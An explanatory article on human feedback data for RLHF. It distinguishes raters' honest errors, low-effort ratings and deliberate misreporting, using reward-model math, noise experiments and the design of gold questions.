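# Telling dishonesty, low effort and honest error apart in human feedback data

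## How ratings are collected, and three reasons they go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it where no program can check the output, such as when judging whether a story holds a reader's attention. They pay people to read responses and say which are better, then train the system to produce responses like the ones they chose. The people who do this work are raters, though research papers also call them annotators, labellers or crowd workers.

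When a rating is wrong, the rater may have lied, skipped the work, or made an honest mistake. A developer with a batch of doubtful ratings has to find out which happened before choosing a remedy.

### From a comparison to a reward model

Raters usually make comparisons, in which they see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. Details vary by project. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, describes a similar task done by contractors for OpenAI. They read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise a set of responses. Their instruction guide defines an excellent response as one that grasps the user's intent, gives accurate help, and reads as clear, natural and "appropriately warm".

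*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons assembled by the chip maker NVIDIA. Raters compared two responses using six grades, from the first being much better to the second being much better, with no grade for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Developers often discard such grades before training and keep only the winner. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winner may not be a good answer, because it only had to beat the other response and both may be wrong.

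Many developers buy this labour from a vendor. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with ratings arriving in weekly batches. NVIDIA's vendors supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vendor for Meta's Community Alignment dataset set hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on country and education. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that some OpenAI assignments paid more than $50 an hour. Raters on a flat hourly rate earn the same whether or not their ratings are right.

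The choices then serve to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which response people will prefer. It gives each response a score, s, and the standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50 per cent chance of winning the comparison. A 1-point lead raises that to 73 per cent, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices more probable. The developer then trains the AI system itself to write responses that score highly.

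This calculation treats a wrong rating the same way as a right one. Suppose the scores already favour A by 2 points, which gives a predicted 88 per cent chance that the rater will choose A. If the rater records A, training adjusts the scores in proportion to the remaining 12 per cent. If the rater records B, for whatever reason, the adjustment is proportional to the 88 per cent, so it is about seven times as large and in the opposite direction. *Lecture 8*, from the website of Lambert's book, lists the rater's own psychology among the things the single score has to combine, along with helpfulness, honesty and length.

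### Why nobody checks most ratings

Checking a rating means making the judgement again, so a developer who checked every rating would pay for the work at least twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies how companies monitor raters, adds two obstacles. First, two people can reasonably prefer different responses, so the checker often has no correct answer to compare against, as there would be for the label on a photograph of a cat. Second, the finished AI system's performance is a poor guide to any one rater's work, because it comes late and reflects many raters at once, along with many other factors.

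Community Alignment, which holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters, illustrates how much checking a careful project does. During the raters' training phase, auditors read the written reasons in a random sample of a little over a thousand conversations. In the main phase, Zhang and colleagues asked for reasons on 28 per cent of the ratings and ran a similar audit. They removed more than 350 raters. But the auditors graded the quality of the reasons, so a well-argued case for the wrong response could pass.

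Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate every task, kept the three closest ratings, and dropped the task if even those differed by more than two points. This method compares raters only with each other, not with a known right answer. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI projects that can involve more than 10,000 contractors, along with reviewers who check other contractors' work, partly for signs that an AI did it.

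Liu and colleagues cite studies that put the noise in many preference datasets above 20 per cent. The figure does not separate the causes of that noise.

### The answer, the judgement and the report

We can tell the causes of a bad rating apart by comparing the answer the task calls for, the judgement the rater reaches, and the report, which is the rating the rater submits. In a sound rating, all three agree.

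The answer a task calls for depends on its instructions. NVIDIA's guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and use length and complexity only to break ties. In their worked example, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the football championship. One response names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, and the other names England but gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the Spain response, although it has two mistakes against one, because the user asked for the winner. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues instead told raters to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, so the answer called for is whatever the rater prefers after careful reading.

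Now suppose that three of NVIDIA's raters all submit the England response.

One rater reads both responses, looks up the final, counts the mistakes and concludes that the England response is better because it has one mistake and the other has two. She has made an *honest error*, meaning that she reached her judgement properly and reported it truthfully, but the judgement is wrong.

Another rater clicks on the response on the right without reading either one, so he has no proper judgement to report. This is *low effort*, which means rating without doing the work that the judgement needs.

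The last rater works out that the Spain response is better but reports that the England one is. This is *deliberate misreporting*, which means knowingly giving a rating that differs from one's own judgement. It is *strategic* when the rater does it to gain something.

An honest error always produces a wrong rating, but low-effort and dishonest ratings can be correct. A rater who picks between two responses at random will choose the right one about half the time. A dishonest rater who misjudges the responses and then reports the opposite of what they believe will also give the right answer by accident. These correct ratings would pass a check, but the developer can't rely on them.

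What counts as "the work" also depends on the information and tools the rater has. *HelpSteer3-Preference* allowed web searches but banned AI tools, while the full protocol in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provided both. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also had the same raters label three comparable sets of data under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their ratings improved a reward model by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and notes on what each task required raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol raised it to 3.2. Because the raters were the same throughout, much of what looks like poor rating may come from missing information, which more effort would not supply.

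Liu and colleagues use a simpler model. A rater either treats a comparison carefully and answers as a random member of the population would, or treats it carelessly and flips a fair coin. The model therefore includes low effort but not honest error or dishonesty. A careful rating cannot be wrong, because it counts as a draw from what people in general prefer, and no rater lies. Liu and colleagues themselves contrast their raters with the strategic ones in other research, who misreport to pull the combined result towards their own interests. The model suits the question of how to pay for effort, but someone who used it to diagnose a doubtful batch of ratings would always blame carelessness.

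### Hard cases

A rater who clicks at random and tells the vendor that she read everything is lying about her work, but her ratings count only as low effort, because she formed no judgement that they could misreport. The same applies to a rater who secretly passes the task to a chatbot.

Guessing what the requester wants to hear is harder to classify, because some tasks call for it. NVIDIA's raters are supposed to apply NVIDIA's priorities, so a rater who asks what the company would prefer is doing his job. On Community Alignment, the same habit is deliberate misreporting whenever the guess differs from the rater's own preference. It can also be low effort. A rater might skim both responses and lean towards the shorter, but submit the longer because he supposes the company likes long answers. Both causes then apply, because he did not read the responses properly and he reported against the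 slight preference he had.

A rater who misreads the guidelines makes an honest error, like the rater in the Euro 2024 example who counted mistakes and so carefully answered the wrong question. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences, describes a version that is harder to notice. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third offering advice one can act on, and each rates consistently by that reading. The paper attributes the problem to the measurement. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, by a former rater, relays complaints about vague or incomplete instructions from raters whom the Guardian interviewed.

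If the rater never opened the guidelines, however, her ratings are both honest error and low effort. She may have made each one carefully, but learning the task is part of the work, and she skipped the reading that all her ratings depend on.

Tiredness can also lead to either honest error or low effort. Liu and colleagues name exhaustion among the ordinary reasons for bad ratings. Suppose a rater near the end of a long shift reads both responses but misses a false date. His error is honest, because he read the responses and believes his rating is right. If he had been too tired to finish reading, it would be low effort. Effort comes in degrees, so some cases between these two fit both descriptions.

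Deadlines similarly make it harder to tell why a rating is bad. The former rater in SlashGear's article found the time allowed too short for a considered answer, as did many of the Guardian's interviewees. A rater without enough time to read has not done the work the judgement needs, whoever is to blame. Low effort describes how a rating was produced, so even a willing worker can give a low-effort rating.

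Some of the same interviewees had to assess medical answers without being qualified to do so. A rater who looks things up and still gets it wrong makes an honest error. If the rater can't tell and just guesses, there is no judgement to report, and the rating is as uninformative as a careless one, even though the rater didn't shirk. An accidental click doesn't fit any of the definitions exactly, because the rater unknowingly submits a rating that differs from their judgement. It is closest to honest error, since the rater meant to tell the truth.

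### Differences of taste, and no preference at all

Two raters can submit opposite ratings without either being wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. In their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences between responses that expressed different values varied widely within every country. When a task asks for the rater's own opinion, this disagreement is the information the developer wants. Strict guidelines leave less room for taste but don't eliminate it. For example, NVIDIA's let a rater choose by length when two responses tie on the more important criteria.

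A rater may also have no preference. Even an attentive rater may find two polite replies to a greeting equally good, but must still pick one if the scale has no middle option. Ghafouri and colleagues, who draw on decades of survey research, call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Such an answer isn't low effort if the rater read both replies and had no preference, and it isn't an error, because the task had no right answer. It does harm only if the developer treats it as a preference. Wang and colleagues avoided some of this harm by excluding from reward-model training any comparison whose ratings averaged out to a tie.

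Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish a further case, in which the rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. The rater reports this preference honestly, and it carries some information about what they care about, but it is weak and may change with the wording or the order of the responses.

### A contractor who did two of the three

In September 2026 Cox reported on a contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies. The contractor described either choosing at random without paying attention or deliberately choosing the worst output to sabotage the training. The contractor was unsure how much difference this made, since hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material.

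This is one anonymous contractor's description of their own conduct, and Cox doesn't say how often they did either thing, so it doesn't show how common sabotage is. It does show that one person's ratings can go wrong for different reasons, so the cause has to be judged for each rating. The random choices were low effort. Choosing the worst output was deliberate misreporting, and it took effort because the contractor had to read and judge the responses first. A contractor trying to pick the worst response could also make an honest mistake and pick a good one. A vendor who assumed a single cause for all of this person's ratings would either miss the sabotage or look for a purpose in random choices.

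## What pattern each cause leaves in the ratings

The contractor Cox interviewed knew which ratings were careless and which were sabotage, but a developer usually has only the ratings. Carelessness, sincere mistakes and lies tend to affect different items, so a developer can look for that difference.

### Three raters with the same score

Suppose three raters judge the same 1,000 comparisons, all clear-cut enough that anyone who read both responses carefully and followed the guidelines would pick the same one. The better response is also the longer one in 80 per cent of the comparisons, both overall and among the 200 that involve medical questions.

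Rater A reads a random 600 of her 1,000 comparisons and gets them right. She guesses on the other 400 without reading them and gets about 200 right.

Rater B reads everything and sincerely believes that longer responses are more helpful. He picks the longer response every time, so he is wrong on the 200 comparisons where the shorter one is better.

Rater C also reads everything, and she always works out which response is better. On the 200 medical questions she knowingly reports the opposite.

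Raters A, B and C are each right 80 per cent of the time, but A's errors come from low effort, B's are honest, and C's are deliberate misreporting. A developer who measured only accuracy would treat all three alike.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use a notation that shows how the three differ. They give each comparison a reliability weight, w, which is the chance that the rater's label matches the true preference and not its opposite. If a truthful rater would choose the first response with probability p, then

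P(rater records the first response) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

A weight of 1 means a truthful label, 0.5 a coin flip and 0 a reversed label. Rater A has a weight of 0.8 on every comparison, because she answers 60 per cent properly and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. Rater B has a weight of 1 where the longer response is better and 0 where it isn't. Rater C has a weight of 0 on medical questions and 1 on everything else. All three raters have an average weight of 0.8.

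A's errors are random and unrelated to any feature of the item. B's and C's errors are systematic, leaning the same way on the same kind of item. The weights don't show motive, and B's and C's weights look alike except for which ones are zero.

### What each cause predicts

| | Rater A (guesses on 40%) | Rater B (favours length) | Rater C (reverses medical answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of error | No lean | Always towards the longer response | Always towards the worse response, on medical questions |
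| Effect of harder comparisons | Guesses stay at 50% right; the careful answers get worse | Errors follow length, not difficulty | Errors on medical questions become rarer |
| Self-consistency | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Effect of higher pay for accuracy | Fewer guesses | None, unless he learns of his mistake | None, unless the bonus outweighs what she gains by misreporting |
| Dependence on topic | None | Only where topics differ in how often short answers are better | Total |

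Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same answer when an item is repeated. If A guesses on a new random 40 per cent of items each time, she is right twice on 64 per cent of repeated items and wrong twice on 4 per cent, so her self-consistency is 68 per cent. If she always guesses on the same items, perhaps because they are long, it rises to 80 per cent. B and C apply a fixed rule, so they never contradict themselves. Low self-consistency is therefore evidence against a rater, but high self-consistency doesn't show that the ratings are right.

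C makes fewer errors on harder questions because a liar who misjudges a comparison gives the right answer by accident. If she judged only 70 per cent of the medical questions correctly, her reversed answers would be right on the other 30 per cent.

B's fixed belief is only one kind of honest error. Many honest mistakes are slips on close calls, which are more common on hard items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates raters who judge which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference. They make more mistakes when the two are nearly equal, which the paper calls more realistic than spreading errors evenly. Errors concentrated on hard items are therefore some evidence of honest slips, since A guesses on easy and hard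 items alike. This evidence is weaker if real careless raters skip whatever looks difficult.

The predictions about pay are theoretical. Liu and colleagues model a rater who chooses how careful to be. Being careful takes effort, but the rater earns more when monitoring finds good work. A bonus makes such a rater more careful. It wouldn't change B's answers, because he already does the work and thinks they are right. C already knows the right answers, so the bonus offers her money to report them, which she can refuse.

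### Why more ratings help with only one of them

Developers often collect several ratings of each comparison and use the majority choice. With three raters like A, each guessing on her own random 40 per cent of comparisons, all three are right 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4 per cent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five such raters it is right 94.2 per cent of the time, and adding more can bring that figure as close to 100 per cent as the developer wants.

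Raters like B all choose the longer response, so they are wrong on the same 200 comparisons, and their majority vote stays 80 per cent accurate whether there are three of them, five or fifty. Similarly, if raters like C all get the same topic wrong, such as medicine, their majority is wrong on every medical question and right on the rest.

The accuracy of the vote depends on whether the raters share their errors. One C on a panel with two A's can do only limited damage, because the A's can outvote her. The panel's overall accuracy is 89.6 per cent, exactly as for three A's, but it is less accurate on medical questions. There, both A's have to be right to beat C, which happens 64 per cent of the time. On everything else, where C is truthful, the panel is right 96 per cent of the time.

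A reward model also pools ratings, even when each comparison is rated only once, because it fits one set of scores to many similar comparisons. In A's ratings, the better response wins 80 per cent of the time, regardless of its topic or length. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores that best fit these ratings put the better response 1.39 points ahead. Perfect ratings would produce a larger gap, but this one still favours the better response, and with enough data the model ranks the responses correctly.

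A model that scores only length fits B's ratings perfectly. C's ratings are fitted perfectly by a model that reverses its scores on medical questions, which it can recognise from the text. Training on more ratings from B or C only reinforces these patterns.

### Experiments with random and systematic errors

An early experiment seemed to show that the type of error doesn't matter. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's choices as correct, corrupted between 5 and 50 per cent of them, and used the results to train a small language model to summarise Reddit posts and reply in a dialogue. They measured how often the trained model's output beat the original model's.

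At noise rates below 30 per cent, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped somewhat with 45 per cent of the labels wrong.

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between three kinds of noise: flipping labels at random, flipping them more often when the two responses had similar scores, and adding random error to the scores themselves. None of these favours long answers or reverses the labels on a particular topic, and all three would tend to cancel out across several raters who made such errors independently. The finding therefore covers raters like A, but not B or C.

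Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, measured how random error in the labels affects a reward model. They trained models on HelpSteer2, the predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, after replacing some of its labels with grades drawn at random from the whole scale. They then tested the models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The model trained on the original labels scored 84.3 per cent. The score fell to 80.4 with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7 with half random and 72.2 with three-quarters random, while guessing would score 50. Rater A, who guesses on 40 per cent, falls between the quarter and half settings.

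Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift, which did almost no harm. With every label shifted, the score was 84.6. Despite its name, the shift moves each grade one step up or down at random, for instance from "better" to "slightly better", and it never reverses which response the rater preferred. B and C get the winner wrong, so this result doesn't show that they are harmless.

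Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, made the most direct comparison. They flipped some labels in Anthropic's HH dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, either at random or by length, so that the data favoured shorter responses. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, and Dr. DPO, a variant meant to withstand noisy labels. The table shows the percentage of test comparisons on which the trained model favoured the response labelled as better.

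| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

At a flip rate of 20 per cent, the error rate of all three invented raters, random flips lowered DPO's score by less than half a point, while flips by length lowered it by 9 points, most of its margin over chance. Dr. DPO handled random flips well, but under flips by length it scored below 50 per cent, worse than guessing. Luo and colleagues note that Dr. DPO treats every comparison alike, so it does not single out the ones that the length rule reversed. Cho and colleagues' own method gives less weight to comparisons whose lead collapses when they change the model slightly. It did better,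 but it also scored lower under flips by length (58.3 per cent) than under random flips (64.9 per cent).

The exact sizes are uncertain. DPO did worse with 10 per cent of labels flipped by length than with 20 per cent, so chance probably moves these figures by a few points. The model is also small, and the bias runs the opposite way from B's. The gap between the two kinds of error is large enough to hold despite these limitations, at least for DPO, where it appears at every flip rate.

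*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to B. It reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on data in which 30 or 50 per cent of the comparisons favoured much longer responses. With DPO, 57 per cent of answers were longer than the starting model's at the lower rate and 61 per cent at the higher. With rDPO, which is designed to correct for a known rate of random flips like A's, the shares were higher, at 69 and 74 per cent.

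It is less clear that the longer answers were worse. Afzali and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and it preferred rDPO's answers to the starting model's 57 and 58 per cent of the time, but DPO's only 36 and 35 per cent of the time. The extra length may have done no harm, or GPT-4 may be biased towards longer answers, as B is. The experiment can't show which, and a judge with that bias would be poorly suited to detecting it in a rater.

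A second experiment in the same paper resembles the case of rater C. Afzali and colleagues reversed 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the labels so that the more harmful response counted as the better one. As the rate rose from 5 to 15 per cent, the average harmfulness of DPO's answers, as scored by a separate reward model, rose from 3.51 to 3.67, and that of rDPO's answers rose from 3.38 to 3.96. Two other methods showed no steady rise. The paper gives no score for training on clean labels, so the total damage is unknown. Afzali and colleagues' own method kept the score below 3 at all three rates, but it needs a separate set of examples of each bias, so the developer must already know what the bias is. A developer who suspected that raters favoured longer answers could put such a set together, but one who employed C would first have to discover that the problem was in medical questions.

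Experiments like these are less common than they should be. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping a fixed share of labels at random as a standard way to simulate noise. A claim that a training method tolerates 20 per cent noise may therefore mean only that it tolerates errors like rater A's. In all of these studies, the researchers introduced the errors themselves, and none trained a model on ratings from people known to be lying.

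### Why ratings alone cannot show intent

B's and C's errors are both systematic and perfectly repeatable, and both resist a majority vote. The developer would like to know which rater is lying. The obstacle is a short argument:

1. The ratings of someone who misreports follow a false preference, one that the rater doesn't hold.
2. A sincere rater who did hold that preference would submit the same ratings.
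3. So nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether the rater is misreporting.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the first premise to model a strategic rater, whose labels come from a manipulated scoring of the responses instead of the true one. Rater C fits this description exactly. Where a truthful rater would choose a medical response with probability p, C chooses it with probability 1 − p. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same 1 − p if both responses' scores change sign, so C rates medical responses as if their scores had the opposite sign.

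Some liars follow no preference, such as a rater who reverses a random fifth of her answers out of spite. The first premise doesn't cover her, but her intent is no easier to detect, because her ratings have the same pattern as A's.

The second premise requires that a sincere rater could submit the same ratings as C. Suppose a rater misreads the guidelines and thinks that on medical questions she should mark the more dangerous response, so that the company can remove it. She works carefully and reports what she concludes, and she submits the same 1,000 ratings as C. Similarly, a liar could submit the same ratings as B by choosing the longer response every time while knowing better.

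The same difficulty arises with real data. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic's HH dataset with the choices of eight highly ranked reward models. In 7 per cent of cases, all eight models' choices differed from the label. In one of these cases, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rater preferred a response that suggests asking the dog over one that suggests a bed and toys.

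Yeh and colleagues had three new annotators judge 40 of these contradicted comparisons and explain their choices. Where most of the new annotators also disagreed with the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64 per cent of the cases to plain mislabelling and the rest to causes such as subjective questions, differing criteria, or two bad responses. This is good evidence that many of the labels were wrong. But the explanations came from the new annotators, not from the person who chose the response about asking the dog. That person may have clicked without reading, misunderstood the task, or picked the worse answer on purpose.

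Even the simpler task of telling whether a rater reversed a particular label can't be done without error. Luo and colleagues assume that the true scores are known, that reversed and truthful labels are equally likely, and that each comparison has one label. They prove that the best possible test is then wrong as often as a truthful rater would choose the lower-scoring response, which is 12 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 2 points. To find every reversal in a dataset, the gaps between scores must grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 40,000 comparisons would require gaps of more than 10 points.

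When the true scores are unknown, the quantity that Luo and colleagues' method minimises also can't distinguish a dataset with 80 per cent of its labels right from one with 80 per cent reversed. Reversing every label and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves that quantity unchanged. The method therefore starts from a model that treats the labels as reliable, which works if most of them are right. That is a sensible assumption about a large workforce, but it fails on medical questions if C supplied all the ratings there.

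### Can other evidence get round the limit?

A developer who found C's pattern might fairly suspect a lie, because few people really want worse medical advice. But that suspicion relies on knowledge of what people tend to want, which isn't in the ratings, and the pattern could have an ordinary explanation such as the misread guideline. A liar who expects scrutiny can also fake a preference that many people sincerely hold, such as a liking for long answers.

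More ratings of the same kind don't help, because C and her sincere double agree on every one of them, but other facts about the rater can. If the developer learns that C answered the same medical questions correctly in another job, that rules out ignorance of medicine. It doesn't rule out a misread guideline, since a rater who marked dangerous responses for removal would also know the medicine. If C can also explain the guideline correctly, a misreading becomes unlikely. A message in which she boasts of sabotage would make sabotage nearly certain. Cox had similar evidence in the contractor's own account, and didn't have to infer sabotage from ratings.

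A developer can also change the conditions, such as by removing whatever the rater stood to gain, and see whether the ratings change. The argument doesn't rule this out, because its second premise compares a liar with a sincere rater only under the original conditions. Under new conditions, a liar may no longer have a reason to lie, while a sincere rater's preferences should stay the same.

The conclusion about ratings alone still stands, because the developer has added something to them. The new evidence also has weaknesses. A liar who notices the change can keep up the false preference, so steady ratings don't prove sincerity. A sincere rater may also change her answers, perhaps because the new conditions led her to reread the guidelines. But a liar has to give something up to keep lying once the reward is gone, while a sincere rater can answer as before without any loss.

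## Gold questions

A developer who has only ratings can compare raters with each other, but raters like B would all agree on the same wrong answers. A *gold question* is a task whose right answer the developer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary tasks to provide an outside standard. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work for the claim that known answers are essential when raters are unreliable or systematically biased.

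To use gold questions, a developer chooses the items, decides the right answer to each (the key), mixes them into the raters' work, scores the raters' answers, and sets a passing score.

### Choosing questions that have an answer

Preference data often lacks a right answer, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) calls a fundamental challenge. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which extends *How Humans Help LLMs*, gives the example of a user asking for the history of the bed. The two responses being compared both trace it from simple platforms through canopied medieval beds to modern mattresses, and neither is clearly better.

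A question like that barely separates careful raters from careless ones. Liu and colleagues reuse the coin-flip model from the earlier paper, with θ as the share of comparisons that a rater treats carefully. If a share p of careful people would choose the answer in the key, then

P(rater matches the key) = θ × p + (1 − θ) × 0.5

Rater A guesses on 40 per cent of her comparisons, so her θ is 0.6. On questions that all careful people answer the same way, she matches the key 80 per cent of the time and a fully careful rater matches it every time, a gap of 20 points. On questions where careful people split 60 to 40, A matches the key 56 per cent of the time and the careful rater 60 per cent. This gap is only 4 points, so the developer would need at least 25 times as many questions to detect it.

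Liu and colleagues want gold questions to have highly certain answers, use the same format as the ordinary tasks, and come from the same distribution. A rater who can spot the gold questions can work carefully on those alone, and her score on them then won't reflect the quality of her other ratings.

To find candidate gold questions, they run the unrated comparisons through an existing reward model, which estimates the probability p that people will prefer the first response. They measure certainty as 2 × |p − 0.5|, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 0 or 1. If one response scores 2 points higher than the other, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a certainty of 0.76. The comparisons with the highest certainty become candidates, and people then check them.

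Liu and colleagues tested this method by comparing a reward model's choices with the recorded labels in six datasets. In most of the datasets, the model matched the label more than 90 per cent of the time on the most certain tenth of the comparisons. Agreement was much lower when the test included less certain comparisons. Two smaller reward models gave similar results.

Not all of those labels record what people preferred. GPT-4 supplied the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, so a match with one of them means only that two AI models agree. For the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and counted the safe one as preferred. The human check is also needed because, even at a match rate just above 90 per cent, the model and the label would conflict on nearly one candidate in ten.

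Choosing by certainty also makes the gold questions a poorer match for the ordinary tasks, because the comparisons the reward model is most certain about are easier, even if they look similar. They may also reflect the model's biases. If the model learned from raters like B, many of its most confident choices would be cases where the better response is also the longer one, and B would get those right. The people who check the candidates can remove bad questions, but they don't see the ones the model didn't select.

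Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found no sign that developers can make the better response more obvious, and so do without the reward model, by pairing a strong AI system's response with a weak one's. He studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between six AI models, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts rated each item. By one way of counting split votes, the crowd workers' verdict differed from the experts' on 48 per cent of comparisons between closely matched models and on 51 per cent of those between models far apart in quality.

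Raters often have no real preference about greetings or routine factual exchanges, so *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests using these exchanges only for basic checks, such as whether a reply is acceptable.

### Fixing the key

The usual way to set the answer key is to have several people answer independently and keep only the questions on which they agree. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when AI systems should apply a user's stored preferences, had three annotators judge each item without seeing any label from the authors, and kept only the items on which all three agreed. It excluded cases such as a distinctive formatting style in formal writing, which one person might find readable and another inappropriate.

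Establishing the correct answers to gold questions takes a lot of labour. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging AI agents that operate computers, used six graduate students and three experienced reviewers. Three students judged each recorded task separately and wrote down their reasons, and the reviewers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours, including a second check of the hardest items.

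Some items never get an agreed answer, so a developer who wants 100 gold questions has to start with more than 100 items. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had PhD students rate comparisons against explicit written criteria and still dropped 15 per cent of the samples because the raters couldn't agree on a winner.

Even a unanimous answer depends on whom the developer asks. On 2,885 of the MultiPref comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. Jha reports that the two pairs chose opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of these, and considers this a minimum because these were the easier items. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on half the comparisons.

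If a developer takes the answer key from experts, a crowd rater who always agrees with her own group when it is unanimous would be marked wrong on about one in eleven of those questions. These are honest errors if the developer wants expert judgement, but if the developer wants to know what ordinary users prefer, the key is wrong on those questions.

An AI model that helps write the key may also lean towards one group. Jha tested three AI judges, and all three agreed with the crowd 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts.

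### Mixing them in, and an experiment with 90 raters

Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) cite a rule of thumb from tasks such as estimating prices, that the number should be the square root of the number of ratings a worker supplies. For 1,000 comparisons, that is about 32. They add that if a developer keeps reusing a small pool of gold questions, workers can learn to recognise them and alert each other.

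Liu and colleagues also tested whether gold questions predict the quality of a rater's other work. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and asked them to pick the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions.

Half of the raters saw two real gold questions, chosen because the reward model had high certainty about which response was better. The other half saw the same two comparisons with an added line identifying the question as an attention check and stating which response to select. All 90 knew that a bonus worth half their base pay depended on answering the check correctly. The table shows how well they did on the seven ordinary comparisons.

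| Type of gold question | Raters who got both gold questions right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that real gold questions are better at identifying good raters. That is plausible, because a rater can obey an instruction without comparing the responses. But the evidence is weak, and they report no significance test. The two gaps differ by 4 points, which is less than a third of one answer out of seven. Even if each half of the sample had split evenly between passes and failures, chance would typically shift that difference by about 6 points. The 11-point gap is harder to explain by chance, unless very few raters failed.

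One instructed question also required raters to select a response that explained how to hurt a former partner on social media, although the general instructions were to choose the safer response. A careful rater who followed the general instructions would have failed this check, which would make the gap for instructed questions look smaller than it should.

The seven ordinary comparisons were easy too, because Liu and colleagues used only those where a reward model gave the labelled response more than a 90 per cent chance of being preferred. The experiment therefore supports using gold questions to predict performance on clear comparisons, but it did not test close ones.

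### Scoring and setting the cut-off

The simplest score is the share of gold questions on which the rater matches the key. Suppose a developer gives each rater 20 gold questions and fails anyone who gets four or more wrong. If a rater has the same chance of error, e, on every question, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k wrong answers out of n:

P(k wrong) = C(n, k) × e^k × (1 − e)^(n − k)

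Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. A rater who is right 95 per cent of the time has a 35.8 per cent chance of making no mistakes, 37.7 per cent of making one, 18.9 per cent of making two and 6.0 per cent of making three. Her chance of passing is the sum of these, 98.4 per cent, so she fails 1.6 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, the test has a 41 per cent chance of missing a rater who is right 80 per cent of the time.

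| Gold questions | Fail at | Rater right 95% of the time fails | Rater right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 or more wrong | 26.4% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 3 or more wrong | 7.5% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 4 or more wrong | 1.6% | 41.1% |
| 100 | 11 or more wrong | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 20 or more wrong | under 0.1% | 46.0% |

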